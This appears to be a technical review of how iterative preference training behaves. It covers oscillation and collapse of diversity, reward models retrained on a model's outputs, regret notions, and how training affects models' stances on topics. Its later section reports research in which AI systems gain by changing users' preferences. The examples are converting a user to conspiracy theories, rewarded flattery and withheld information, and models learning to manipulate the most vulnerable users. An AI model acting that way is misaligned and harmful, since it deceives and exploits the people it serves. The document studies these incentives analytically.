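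Bounded regret does not imply that the last policy settles. In the continuous-time limit of plain multiplicative weights, the policy in a three-response cycle moves around a closed loop forever, and its logits stay within a fixed range. The total payoff of any single response against the policy also stays within a fixed range, because it equals the change in that response's log-probability plus a constant. Regret adds up payoffs over time, so it stays bounded as gains on one side of the loop cancel losses on the other.

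In zero-sum games, the proof that the KL divergence falls gives a guarantee for the final policy, which a regret bound alone does not. No such proof exists for games with different judges, where the guarantee covers only the average of joint play. To use that average, a developer would have to pick one round at random and deploy every player's policy from that round. The guarantee would not cover a single final model.

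## Training on the model's own outputs: oscillation and collapse

Penalties and optimistic updates change the algorithm. Many developers instead repeat an ordinary method, mix old data with new, and replace the reference model from time to time. Chen, He and colleagues model this practice for IPO with three settings:

- α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the reference follows the current model. The reference in round t is proportional to πₜ^α · π_ref^(1−α), where π_ref never changes.
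- λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the compared responses that the current model writes. The rest come from a fixed source π₀, such as an older model.
- η is the step size, which they write as β.

By IPO's closed form, one exact round is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(η · win rate of y against μₜ), with μₜ = λπₜ + (1−λ)π₀.

Plain self-play has α = λ = 1. INPO has λ = 1 and α = 1 − ητ, so choosing α and η also fixes the anchor strength, τ = (1−α)/η.

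### Oscillation in a symmetric cycle

If three responses beat one another in a cycle by the same margin a, and π_ref and π₀ are uniform, then the uniform policy is an equilibrium. Whether training converges to it depends on how one round changes a small deviation d from uniform, where d is a list of three numbers that sum to zero.

1. Near a probability of one third, log-probabilities change three times as fast as probabilities, so the deviation in log-probabilities is 3d. The reference carries over a fraction α of it, or 3αd.
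2. The model writes only a fraction λ of the data, so the payoffs change by λMd, and the step adds ηλMd to the log-probabilities.
3. Converting back to probabilities divides by three. The new deviation is αd + (ηλ/3)Md.

On such deviations M has eigenvalues ±i√3a, which means that it turns d through a right angle and multiplies its length by √3a. The eigenvalues of the whole update are therefore α ± iηλa/√3. Because the two parts of the new deviation are perpendicular, each round multiplies the squared length of the deviation by

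α² + a²η²λ²/3.

If this quantity exceeds 1, deviations grow and the policy oscillates. When α = 1, the quantity exceeds 1 for any positive η and λ, so adding old data slows the growth but cannot stop it. When α is below 1, the oscillations stay bounded, because the log-ratio of any two responses ends up within η/(1−α) of its value under the fixed reference.

Chen, He and colleagues also prove that training converges to a single policy from every full-support starting point, whatever the preferences, if

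α + ηλ‖M‖/2 < 1.

Here ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a list of numbers. The proof measures the distance between two policies using their log-probabilities and shows that every round shrinks it. The reference keeps a fraction α of this distance. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities at least halves the distance, M stretches the result by at most ‖M‖, and the step multiplies it by ηλ. The condition becomes very strict with many responses, since ‖M‖ can grow in proportion to their number.

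For the symmetric cycle, ‖M‖ is a√3. With a = 0.3, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees convergence for η below about 1.9, and the uniform policy is unstable for η above 5. Between these values, training converges if it starts close enough to the uniform policy, but neither result covers distant starting points. In an exact calculation with η = 3, starting from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), every probability is within 0.03 of one third after ten rounds. This suggests the theorem's limit on η is stricter than necessary, though one run can't rule out other outcomes. Halving λ doubles both thresholds.

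With the settings used in INPO's experiments (η = 200 and α = ⅔), an exact update would be stable only for symmetric cycles with margins below about 0.0065. DPO's steps are roughly four times larger, and its condition correspondingly has 4a in place of a, so the instability threshold in the example falls from 5 to 1.25.

With λ = 0, the payoffs no longer depend on the model, so changes to the model can't make training oscillate. Training can still settle on a bad policy. If the old data contain the running example's three responses equally often and α = 1, the model ends up always giving response c, which loses to response a 80% of the time.

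### Convergence to a single response

Chen, He and colleagues study a second case, in which preferences are strongly transitive, so the responses have a consistent order. They prove that with α = 1, the probability of the best response approaches 1 if it is strictly better than the second-best. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, falls to zero.

An example with two responses shows why. Suppose judges prefer the first with probability 0.9. Its win rate against any mixture of the two is then 0.4 higher than the second's, so every round adds 0.4η to its log-odds. With α = 1, the log-odds grow without limit. With α < 1, each round also shrinks the earlier additions, and the log-odds settle at the reference's log-odds plus 0.4η/(1−α). The table gives the final probability of the first response for η = 1 and a uniform reference.

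| α | Judges prefer it 90% of the time | Judges prefer it 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.502 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.525 |
| 0.99 | almost 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 1, a 51% majority is enough to eliminate the other response. Starting from equal probabilities, the preferred response reaches 99% after about 460 rounds at η = 1, or five rounds at η = 100.

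If one response beats every other, training that converges to a Nash policy also loses diversity. The only Nash policy always gives that response, so the duality gap and the entropy both go to zero as training approaches it. A developer who plots only the gap will see the run succeed but miss the collapse in diversity.

This is what a developer wants for an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but it is much less attractive when 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A policy that gives both answers equally often has a duality gap of only 0.01, so eliminating the second answer barely improves the policy as measured by the judges' preferences.

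Exact training does not reduce variety among equally good responses. They receive equal payoffs, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes if the reference fully follows the model. For the same reason, training can't restore variety the model has already lost. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this point about DPO and adds an entropy term that raises the probabilities of rare correct responses by a larger factor than those of common ones.

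Chen, He and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference cannot prevent concentration in the long run, because its influence fades. When α is below 1, however, the formula still includes the reference's full log-odds. With η = 1 and α = 0.9, a reference that gives the better response only 1% of the time lowers the final probability in the 90% case from 0.98 to 0.36. A uniform reference adds nothing to the log-odds, so it does fail to prevent collapse when η/(1−α) is large.

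### The HelpSteer simulations

To test these predictions, Chen, He and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A language model wrote four responses to each prompt, and annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as in HelpSteer2, including helpfulness and verbosity. They rated each response separately, without comparing it to the others.

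The simulations therefore use constructed preferences. For each of the six pairs among a prompt's four responses, Chen, He and colleagues picked one of the five attributes at random. They set the preference probability to σ of the difference in ratings on that attribute, so a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Of 7,497 prompts, 118 (1.6%) had a cycle and 4,924 (66%) had strongly transitive preferences. The simulations left out the remaining third, which had neither.

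This construction raises the count in some ways and lowers it in others. Using one attribute for every pair could never produce a cycle, so all 118 cycles depend on changing the attribute between pairs. A judge who weighed all five attributes at once would probably produce fewer cycles, because averaging the five probabilities comes close to ranking responses by their average rating. The count is lowered by ties, which are common with whole-number ratings and cannot be part of a cycle, and by overlap between attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between correctness and helpfulness, so switching between those two often leaves the winner unchanged. If all six preferences were independent coin flips without ties, 62.5% of prompts would have a cycle.

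The 1.6% is closer than it looks to the 57% that Pásztor and colleagues found with 20 responses per prompt, because four responses contain only four groups of three, while 20 contain 1,140. If each of the 118 prompts has one cyclic group, roughly one group in 250 is cyclic. The 57% corresponds to about one in 1,350, if cycles occur independently across groups.

Chen, He and colleagues ran the exact update for 3,000 rounds on each matrix. On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and with ηλ, though it varied widely between matrices. On the strongly transitive ones, raising α or η drove the final entropy towards zero. These results confirm that the formulas apply beyond symmetric examples. The experiments used no language model, so they don't test training with shared weights.

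When Chen, He and colleagues varied λ separately, more data from the current model slightly raised the final entropy, although their summary lists such data among the causes of collapse. Their bound on collapse for α below 1 contains a factor of λ that the update does not justify, since λ affects only the mixture that responses compete against.

That mixture can widen or narrow the gaps between responses' win rates. Suppose four responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the model goes from sampling them equally to always giving the best one, the win-rate gap between the first and second responses widens from 0.17 to 0.23, but the gap between the first and last narrows from 0.53 to 0.45. Chen, He and colleagues prove that sampling better responses more often widens the gaps among a small group of good, well-separated responses when a long tail of poor ones loses to all of them.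 Outside such cases, the effect depends on the preferences.

### What a skewed reference does in one round

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a loss of diversity that can occur without repeated training. They want a model to give each response as often as people would choose it. If 70% of people prefer one of two drinks, the model should recommend it 70% of the time. With accurate Bradley–Terry scores and a penalty weight of 1, RLHF multiplies the reference model's odds of recommending that drink by 7/3. If the reference is uniform, the trained model recommends the drink the desired 70% of the time, but if the reference already recommends it 90% of the time, the trained model does so 95% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the case where the trained model almost never gives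 the minority's choice because the reference almost never does.

Repeating the round makes this worse, even from a uniform start. If each round uses the latest model as its reference and the scores stay fixed, the share rises from 70% after one round to 84% after two and almost 99% after five.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)) and doesn't depend on the reference, so repeating the training would not compound the preference. Rewarding entropy over all strings would encourage gibberish, so the practical version applies the entropy reward only to responses that are sufficiently likely under the reference.

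Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preference between them. Their method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B. But this divergence may be a poor guide to variety. In one set of Llama runs it fell from 1.53 to 1.33, while entropy was 0.90 with their method and 0.92 with ordinary RLHF, and answers became nearly twice as long.

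The evidence for collapse has a similar weakness. For most pairs, the reference model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain this, because a response's probability shrinks with every additional token. Such a model could still express two opinions equally often, in many wordings. Matching people's choices is also a doubtful target for factual questions, because the model would repeat a popular mistake as often as people prefer it.

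### Retraining on outputs that people select

A developer can apply the multiplicative-weights update without intending to. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in later training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyses this loop. In each round, the model generates K candidates and a user chooses one with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs, with no penalty and no rejected examples.

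As K grows, an exact round approaches a Hedge step with η = 1, which multiplies each output's probability by exp(r(y)) and then normalizes. In this limit, t rounds give the same result as one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. A smaller K limits the step, because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round.

With K = 2, each output's probability is multiplied by twice its win rate against the current model. This rule is also well defined when no score fits the preferences. In the running example, one round changes the probabilities from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to about (0.156, 0.460, 0.384). If m(y) is the margin of y against the current model, the factor is 1 + 2m(y), and the KL divergence from a full-support Nash policy changes by minus the Nash-weighted average of ln(1 + 2m(y)). The margins average zero under the Nash policy and the logarithm is concave, so the divergence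 can't fall. Imitating people's choices therefore makes the model spiral outwards in a cycle, as exact IPO does.

Ferbach and colleagues assume fixed scores, which rule out cycles. They prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), and that this variance goes to zero. If the first model gives the highest-scoring outputs a positive total probability, the trained model converges to the first model restricted to those outputs. Equally good outputs keep their original proportions, as they do under exact IPO with α = 1.

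Mixing in reference data also prevents this collapse. If a share s of each round's data consists of chosen outputs and the rest comes from a fixed reference, every output keeps at least 1 − s of its reference probability, however badly it scores. A KL penalty guarantees no such minimum, and a weak one lets an output's probability shrink almost to zero. Ferbach and colleagues also bound the total drift when s is below 1/K. With K = 4 candidates and s = 0.1, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds 0.41 nats.

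Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the score favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. When the score was a classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the data were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to users whose preferences change with the model, and includes tests on text from GPT-2, a small early language model.

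Collapse without selection has a different cause. *No Model Required* (2026) reviews findings that models repeatedly trained on their own unselected text lose rare outputs and become less varied. Without selection, every output has the same payoff, so an exact update would leave the model unchanged. The loss must come from finite samples, which miss rare outputs, and from imperfect training.

### Diversity in trained language models

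Much of the diversity that language models lose after pretraining can be lost before any preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of one base model through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Averaged over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the version trained to reason at length and 38% in the ordinary version. DPO then removed more from the ordinary version, which had more left. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. A third version, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

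Whether diversity rises or falls also depends on how it is measured. On creative writing prompts, the reasoning version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The theorems describe a policy over exact strings, and such a policy could gain entropy while its stories become more alike.

Reinforcement learning on problems with right answers can quickly concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs. *iGRPO* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on mathematics with GRPO, a method that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. Entropy per token fell from 2.45 nats to 0.42 in the first 30% of training, then stayed flat. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy and variety of wording fell together in Llama 3.1 8B, with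 a rank correlation of 0.89 between them. Entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Some of this concentration is intended, because most possible answers to a mathematics problem are wrong and training is meant to make them less likely.

Another kind of collapse looks more like a fault in how networks implement the update. *ECHO* (2026) studies vocabulary collapse during preference optimisation in 17 model families and traces it to a hidden offset that adds the same bias to the model's token scores. Subtracting that bias during generation undoes the collapse. A single correction would probably not work if the model had learned to give only the winning response to each prompt.

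Training on a model's own outputs can also increase diversity if the developer selects for it. In *Formal Disco* (2026), a model repeatedly trained on programs that it had written and formally verified, with entropy over four program features as an explicit objective. By the last round, its programs were more varied on nearly every feature than the starting set, which stronger models had written. The gain applies to the features the researchers chose to measure, and someone must decide in advance which differences between responses such an objective should preserve.

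## When the preferences change during training

The convergence theorems assume that the preference matrix is the same in every round. In practice, it can change when a developer hires new raters or replaces the judge, and many developers retrain the judge on the model's latest outputs. The model's outputs may also change what its users want.

### How far an equilibrium moves

In Munos and colleagues' example of a divided public, a small change in the preferences changes the Nash policy only slightly. Each of three groups has a firm preference about one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Group 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each margin in the combined preferences is half the size of one group, so the Nash policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities equal to the shares of groups 3, 2 and 1.

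If group 1 makes up 32.3% of people and the other two groups 33.8% each, the Nash policy is (0.338, 0.338, 0.323). If group 1 grows to 34.3% and the other two shrink equally, the Nash policy becomes (0.328, 0.328, 0.343). No probability changes by more than 0.02, but the same shift makes the score-maximising policy described earlier switch completely from y₁ to y₂.

Nash policies are not always this steady. With only two responses, the only Nash policy always gives the one that most judges prefer, so it switches completely when support for the first response falls from 50.1% to 49.9%. The running example can jump as well. As the preference for a over c weakens from 80% towards 50%, the Nash policy moves smoothly from (0.36, 0.27, 0.36) towards (½, 0, ½). Once a bare majority prefers c to a, c beats both alternatives and the Nash policy always gives c. *What game are we playing?* (2018) notes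 such jumps as a general property of equilibria in zero-sum games.

These jumps affect the model's behaviour much more than its win rate. If no preference probability changes by more than δ, no response can beat the old Nash policy with probability above 1/2 + δ, so the policy's duality gap is at most 2δ. In the two-response case, a model that keeps giving the first response after the preference for it falls to 49.9% has a gap of 0.002. A developer who cares only about win rates could leave the model unchanged, but further training towards the new Nash policy would make it always give the second response.

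Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy removes the jumps. Let π and ρ be the penalised equilibria for two sets of margins, M and M′, with the same reference policy and penalty strength τ.

1. The steps that proved the equilibrium unique now give KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π) = (π − ρ)ᵀ(Mπ − M′ρ)/τ.
2. Rewrite Mπ − M′ρ as M(π − ρ) + (M − M′)ρ. The first part contributes nothing, because M is antisymmetric.
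3. If no margin changed by more than δ, every entry of (M − M′)ρ lies between −δ and δ. The right side is then at most δD/τ, where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is at least D²/2, so the left side is at least D². Therefore D is at most δ/τ.

The total probability of any group of responses can change by at most half of D, or δ/(2τ). *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proves the corresponding bound of (δ/τ)² on the KL divergence and extends it to players who give extra weight to bad outcomes.

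If no preference probability moves by more than one percentage point, the share of any kind of response changes by at most 5 points at τ = 0.1 and 50 points at τ = 0.01. At INPO's τ of about 0.0017, the bound gives no useful limit once preferences move by more than about a third of a point. The actual change can also be large. With two responses and a uniform reference, a shift in preference from 51% to 49% moves the first response's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 at τ = 0.1, from 0.73 to 0.27 at τ = 0.01, and from almost 1 to almost 0 at τ = 0.001. Moving the reference, as COMAL and MPO do, removes both the bias and this protection.

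Policies trained on scores behave the same way. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the score-maximising policy jumps wherever two responses tie for best. Splitting the probability evenly between tied responses does not prevent the jump, because the slightest change in scores breaks the tie. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the policy changes by at most δ/(2α) when the whole response counts as one choice. When each token is a separate choice and rewards are discounted by γ per token, the bound is multiplied by 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Xu also notes that the jumps can be useful, because a small extra reward for correct formatting or brevity can settle a tie in the developer's favour.

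If preferences drift slowly, a method that converges for fixed preferences can follow them. Under the condition that Chen, He and colleagues give for convergence, each round shrinks the policy's distance from the equilibrium by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 10% and the drift moves the equilibrium by a distance d per round, the policy ends up at most 10d from the equilibrium. This argument works only if there is a limit on how much the preferences move per round, and there is no obvious limit when the judge is retrained on the model's own outputs.

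### A reward model retrained on the model's outputs

A reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining the reward model can fail to solve this, because each policy update treats the reward model as constant even though the update will change it.

For example, suppose answers differ only in length, y, measured in hundreds of words. An answer's true quality is y(4 − y), which peaks at 200 words. The reward model can only give a score proportional to length, r = wy, so it can't represent this peak. After retraining on answers of length y, it fits their quality exactly with w = 4 − y.

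At 200 words, w is 2 and the score is 4, which is correct. But the reward model predicts a score of 6 for 300 words, where the true quality is 3, so the next policy update makes the answers longer. Retraining at 300 words lowers w to 1, which gives the correct score for the current answers but still wrongly favours longer ones. Without a KL penalty, small updates, each followed by retraining, continue until the answers reach 400 words and their true quality is zero.

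For the general case, let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that retraining produces from the policy's outputs. By the chain rule, the full effect of changing the policy is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary training uses only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term, and they call the damage from leaving it out "alignment collapse". Alignment collapse differs from the loss of diversity that occurs under fixed preferences. In the length example, the first term is w = 4 − y and the second is −y. Their sum, 4 − 2y, is zero at 200 words, where quality is highest.

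Gauthier and colleagues show that including the second term amounts to changing each response's payoff. The corrected payoff is the reward model's score plus an estimate of how much training on that response would raise or lower the scores of the policy's outputs in general. With these payoffs, one exact round is still a multiplicative-weights step.

The exact correction takes too much computation for a large reward model. Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) instead accounts for how training on a response would change that response's own score. FPO lowers the payoff of a response that the reward model overrates, because training on it would lower its score, and raises the payoff of one that the model underrates. The "relaxed" version requires the true quality or true preferences, which a developer does not have. The "lookahead" version estimates the reward model's error from how its predictions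 changed at its last update.

The theory assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit, with a loss that curves upwards in every direction. In a test with a small neural network, Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked during training. At most of these points, the correction that takes less computation still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one based on the full formula.

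The same small-network experiments suggest that retraining is most dangerous when the reward model is too simple for the preferences it has to represent, or forgets what it learned about earlier outputs. The policy chose a list of ten numbers, and true quality peaked sharply at one target. When the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units, the policy stayed far from the target under ordinary training but came close to it under relaxed FPO. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse without any correction. Keeping all the earlier training data also worked, but increasing the number of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not help consistently.

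The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human judges and favored text that was more predictable to it. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short responses to a prompt, the method picked one, and training made the policy more likely to produce it. The frozen copy then compared the chosen response with one of its own, and the reward model trained on the result. After training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

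| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's win rate without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8 |

The relaxed version used the simulated judge's evaluations of all eight candidates to choose one, while ordinary training used only the evaluation of the response it had already chosen. This gave the relaxed version an advantage unrelated to foresight. The lookahead version did not have this advantage, so its result is the fairer test, but its lead is small. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and they trained the policies with a single random seed. They also report results only for the finished policies, so the experiment does not show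 that ordinary training had collapsed. The evidence for collapse comes from the small simulations.

A model of pairwise preferences is less prone to this problem because its correct predictions do not depend on the policy. But it can still be too simple or have too little data about new responses. Gauthier and colleagues derive a similar missing term for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons.

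### What regret guarantees when payoffs change

Hedge's regret bound still holds when the developer retrains the judge every round. But ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed option on the payoffs that occurred, and the learner's own choices may have shaped those payoffs.

Ordinary regret leaves out how the model's answers change later scores, as the length example shows. Suppose answers can have at most 400 words. As they approach that length, w approaches zero, so the reward model scores every length near zero. No fixed length would have earned much more on those scores, so ordinary regret per round goes to zero. But if the model had written 200-word answers from the start, the retrained reward model would have scored them 4 in nearly every round.

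| Kind of regret | The learner's payoff is compared with | Payoffs used for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the best single option | those that occurred |
| Dynamic | a sequence of options that can change every round | those that occurred |
| Policy | the best single option | those that would have occurred if the learner had always chosen it |

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret for payoffs that react to the learner. If uₜ depends on all the learner's choices so far, policy regret is

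max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

A learner can achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad instead of choosing well. For example, it could keep choosing an option that makes every option do equally badly afterward.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret if the payoffs can depend on the whole past. In the proof, one particular first choice makes every option pay nothing from then on, and any other makes every option pay the maximum. Ordinary regret is zero because all options pay the same in every round. But if a learner has any chance of making the bad first choice, its expected policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

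A guarantee is possible if payoffs depend only on the last m choices. The learner repeats each choice for a block of rounds longer than m, then updates once using the block's average payoff. This turns ordinary regret of order √T into policy regret of order T^(2/3), which is worse but still goes to zero per round. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines limited memory in terms of policies instead of single actions, which fits fine-tuning better. The response must settle once the learner has kept the same policy for m rounds. A judge that the developer trains from scratch on the last m rounds of outputs would meet this condition. Retaining all the earlier data would break it, although doing so prevented collapse in the simulations of Gauthier and colleagues. The theorem about unlimited memory covers the worst possible reaction, and a real judge may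 react much more helpfully.

Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give an example in which a learner whose last two choices were the same earns ½ for repeating that choice and 1 for switching. If its last two choices differed, it earns 0. Always choosing the same option earns ½ per round, the best possible long-run average, but ordinary regret is also ½ per round because switching would have earned 1 each time. A learner can keep ordinary regret low here only by earning almost nothing, which makes its policy regret high.

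This conflict disappears when both players in a fixed game use learning rules that change their strategies slowly, such as multiplicative weights. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that both players then have low policy regret as well. This is encouraging for self-play with fixed preferences, but their definition of policy regret considers changes to only the learner's last m choices, where m must be small compared with √T. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an opponent or judge that gradually adapts to the learner over the entire run.

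Dynamic regret suits preferences that change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as new fashions or a new team of raters. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, notes that a guarantee on dynamic regret is strictly stronger than one on ordinary regret. According to *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021), no such guarantee is possible in the worst case without some limit on how much the payoffs or the comparison sequence change. The usual measure of change is the path length P, the sum of the distances between successive members of the comparison sequence. According to *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024), the best possible bound over T rounds for a broad class of online problems is a constant times √(PT). Regret per round still goes to zero if the best response changes only occasionally, but the bound doesn't guarantee this if the best response changes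 by a fixed amount every round, because P then grows in proportion to T.

Plain multiplicative weights adapts slowly to such changes because it never discounts old payoffs. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the first of two responses for 100 rounds, and then 60% prefer the second. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 1, the first response reaches a probability of 0.99995 before the change, and the model takes another 100 rounds to return to equal probabilities. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, each update shrinks the effect of earlier payoffs by 10%. The first response then never exceeds 0.73, and the second overtakes it seven rounds after the change. Anchoring to the reference, which makes training converge, also helps the model adapt, but the model then follows the majority less closely.

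### When the model changes what people want

Policy regret can favor the wrong behavior when the judge is a person, even though it seems like the right standard for a judge that reacts to the model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences depend on what an AI system does. In one example, the system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, and gives the first one a reward of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences.

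A system that always shows Bob conspiracy theories has no ordinary regret after the first few steps, because the converted Bob wants to see them. A system that never shows them has no ordinary regret either, because the original Bob wants to be left alone. Policy regret differs between the two systems, but it is lower for the one that converts Bob, because converting him earns more total reward over three or more steps.

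FPO-style foresight would have the same problem here. In Gauthier and colleagues' theory, true quality is fixed, so retraining pulls the reward model back towards it. But if the model's outputs change people's preferences, a system that accounts for its own influence also gains by making people easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this incentive is general when the system maximises the reward people give at each moment. Their theorem covers cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If people's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, every policy that is optimal over a sufficiently long period causes the change. This holds whether or not people would have agreed to the change beforehand.

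Fine-tuning usually scores one response at a time, which rules out plans that need many conversations but not influence within a single response. Carroll and colleagues note that raters in RLHF judge a response after reading it, so training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient information. A short horizon can also encourage influence that a longer one would discourage, such as clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of the reader's trust.

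*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* cites more recent work by Williams and colleagues (2025), in which models learned to identify and manipulate the small fraction of users who were most vulnerable. This behaviour would barely change an average win rate, because it involves so few people.

Collecting fresh preferences may not reveal the problem. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, a new survey will record that he likes conspiracy theories, and a reward model retrained on his answers will reward showing him more of them. But always using his original preferences ignores changes of mind that he reached for good reasons. It can also make people unhappy by their own later standards. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that keeps following his original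 preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones based on a person's current, original and final preferences, and on the preferences the person would have developed without the system. Each objective either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might pass that test in some cases, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes.

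## Measurements of models' values during and after fine-tuning

People usually use the phrase "a model's values" to mean more than its responses to one prompt. They expect an honest model to be honest on many subjects, after further training, and in situations its developers never foresaw. The convergence theorems describe the probabilities of responses to a prompt under one preference matrix, so they cover some of these expectations much better than others.

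Consistency across prompts is the easiest to cover. Suppose a researcher defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability, over a set of questions, that its answer supports a certain position. This average is a weighted sum of response probabilities, so it settles if those probabilities settle during training for every question in the set. But the theorem has to apply to each question separately, and training rarely includes them all.

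The theorems are harder to apply to whether a model's values persist, because they assume that the preferences stay the same. A later exact round with the opposite payoffs and the same step size cancels the earlier round and returns the model to its starting point.

The theory predicts almost nothing about how a model will behave in new situations. It gives each prompt its own table of probabilities, so training on one prompt leaves the answers to all others unchanged. In a network that shares its weights across prompts, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, and the theory does not predict how.

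Under multiplicative weights, payoffs add to a response's log-odds, so a rare response needs many rounds or a large step to become common. Suppose a model supports some law in 30% of its answers and opposes it in 5%. Training that multiplies the odds of support by 20 raises support to 90%, but training that multiplies the odds of opposition by 20 raises opposition only to 51%.

### Stances during supervised and preference training

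Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's value on a topic in almost exactly this way, as the average probabilities that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They asked models 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many checkpoints during training. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

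Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

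The multiplicative-weights theory does not cover these changes, which come from supervised training. Supervised training that fit its examples exactly would replace the model's distribution of answers with that of the examples, no matter how rarely the model had given such answers before. Training on the WildChat answers may still pass on the effects of preference training indirectly, because GPT-3.5 had already been trained on human preferences when it generated them.

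Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, using DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) and SimPO (a method similar to DPO but without a reference policy). They describe the resulting drift as minimal. In their figures for three topics, most changes were 0.13 or smaller, but SimPO raised support for climate action by a non-negligible 0.27.

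They attribute the small changes to the data, because in most pairs the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style. Multiplicative weights also predicts small changes in this case, since responses with equal payoffs keep the same relative probabilities.

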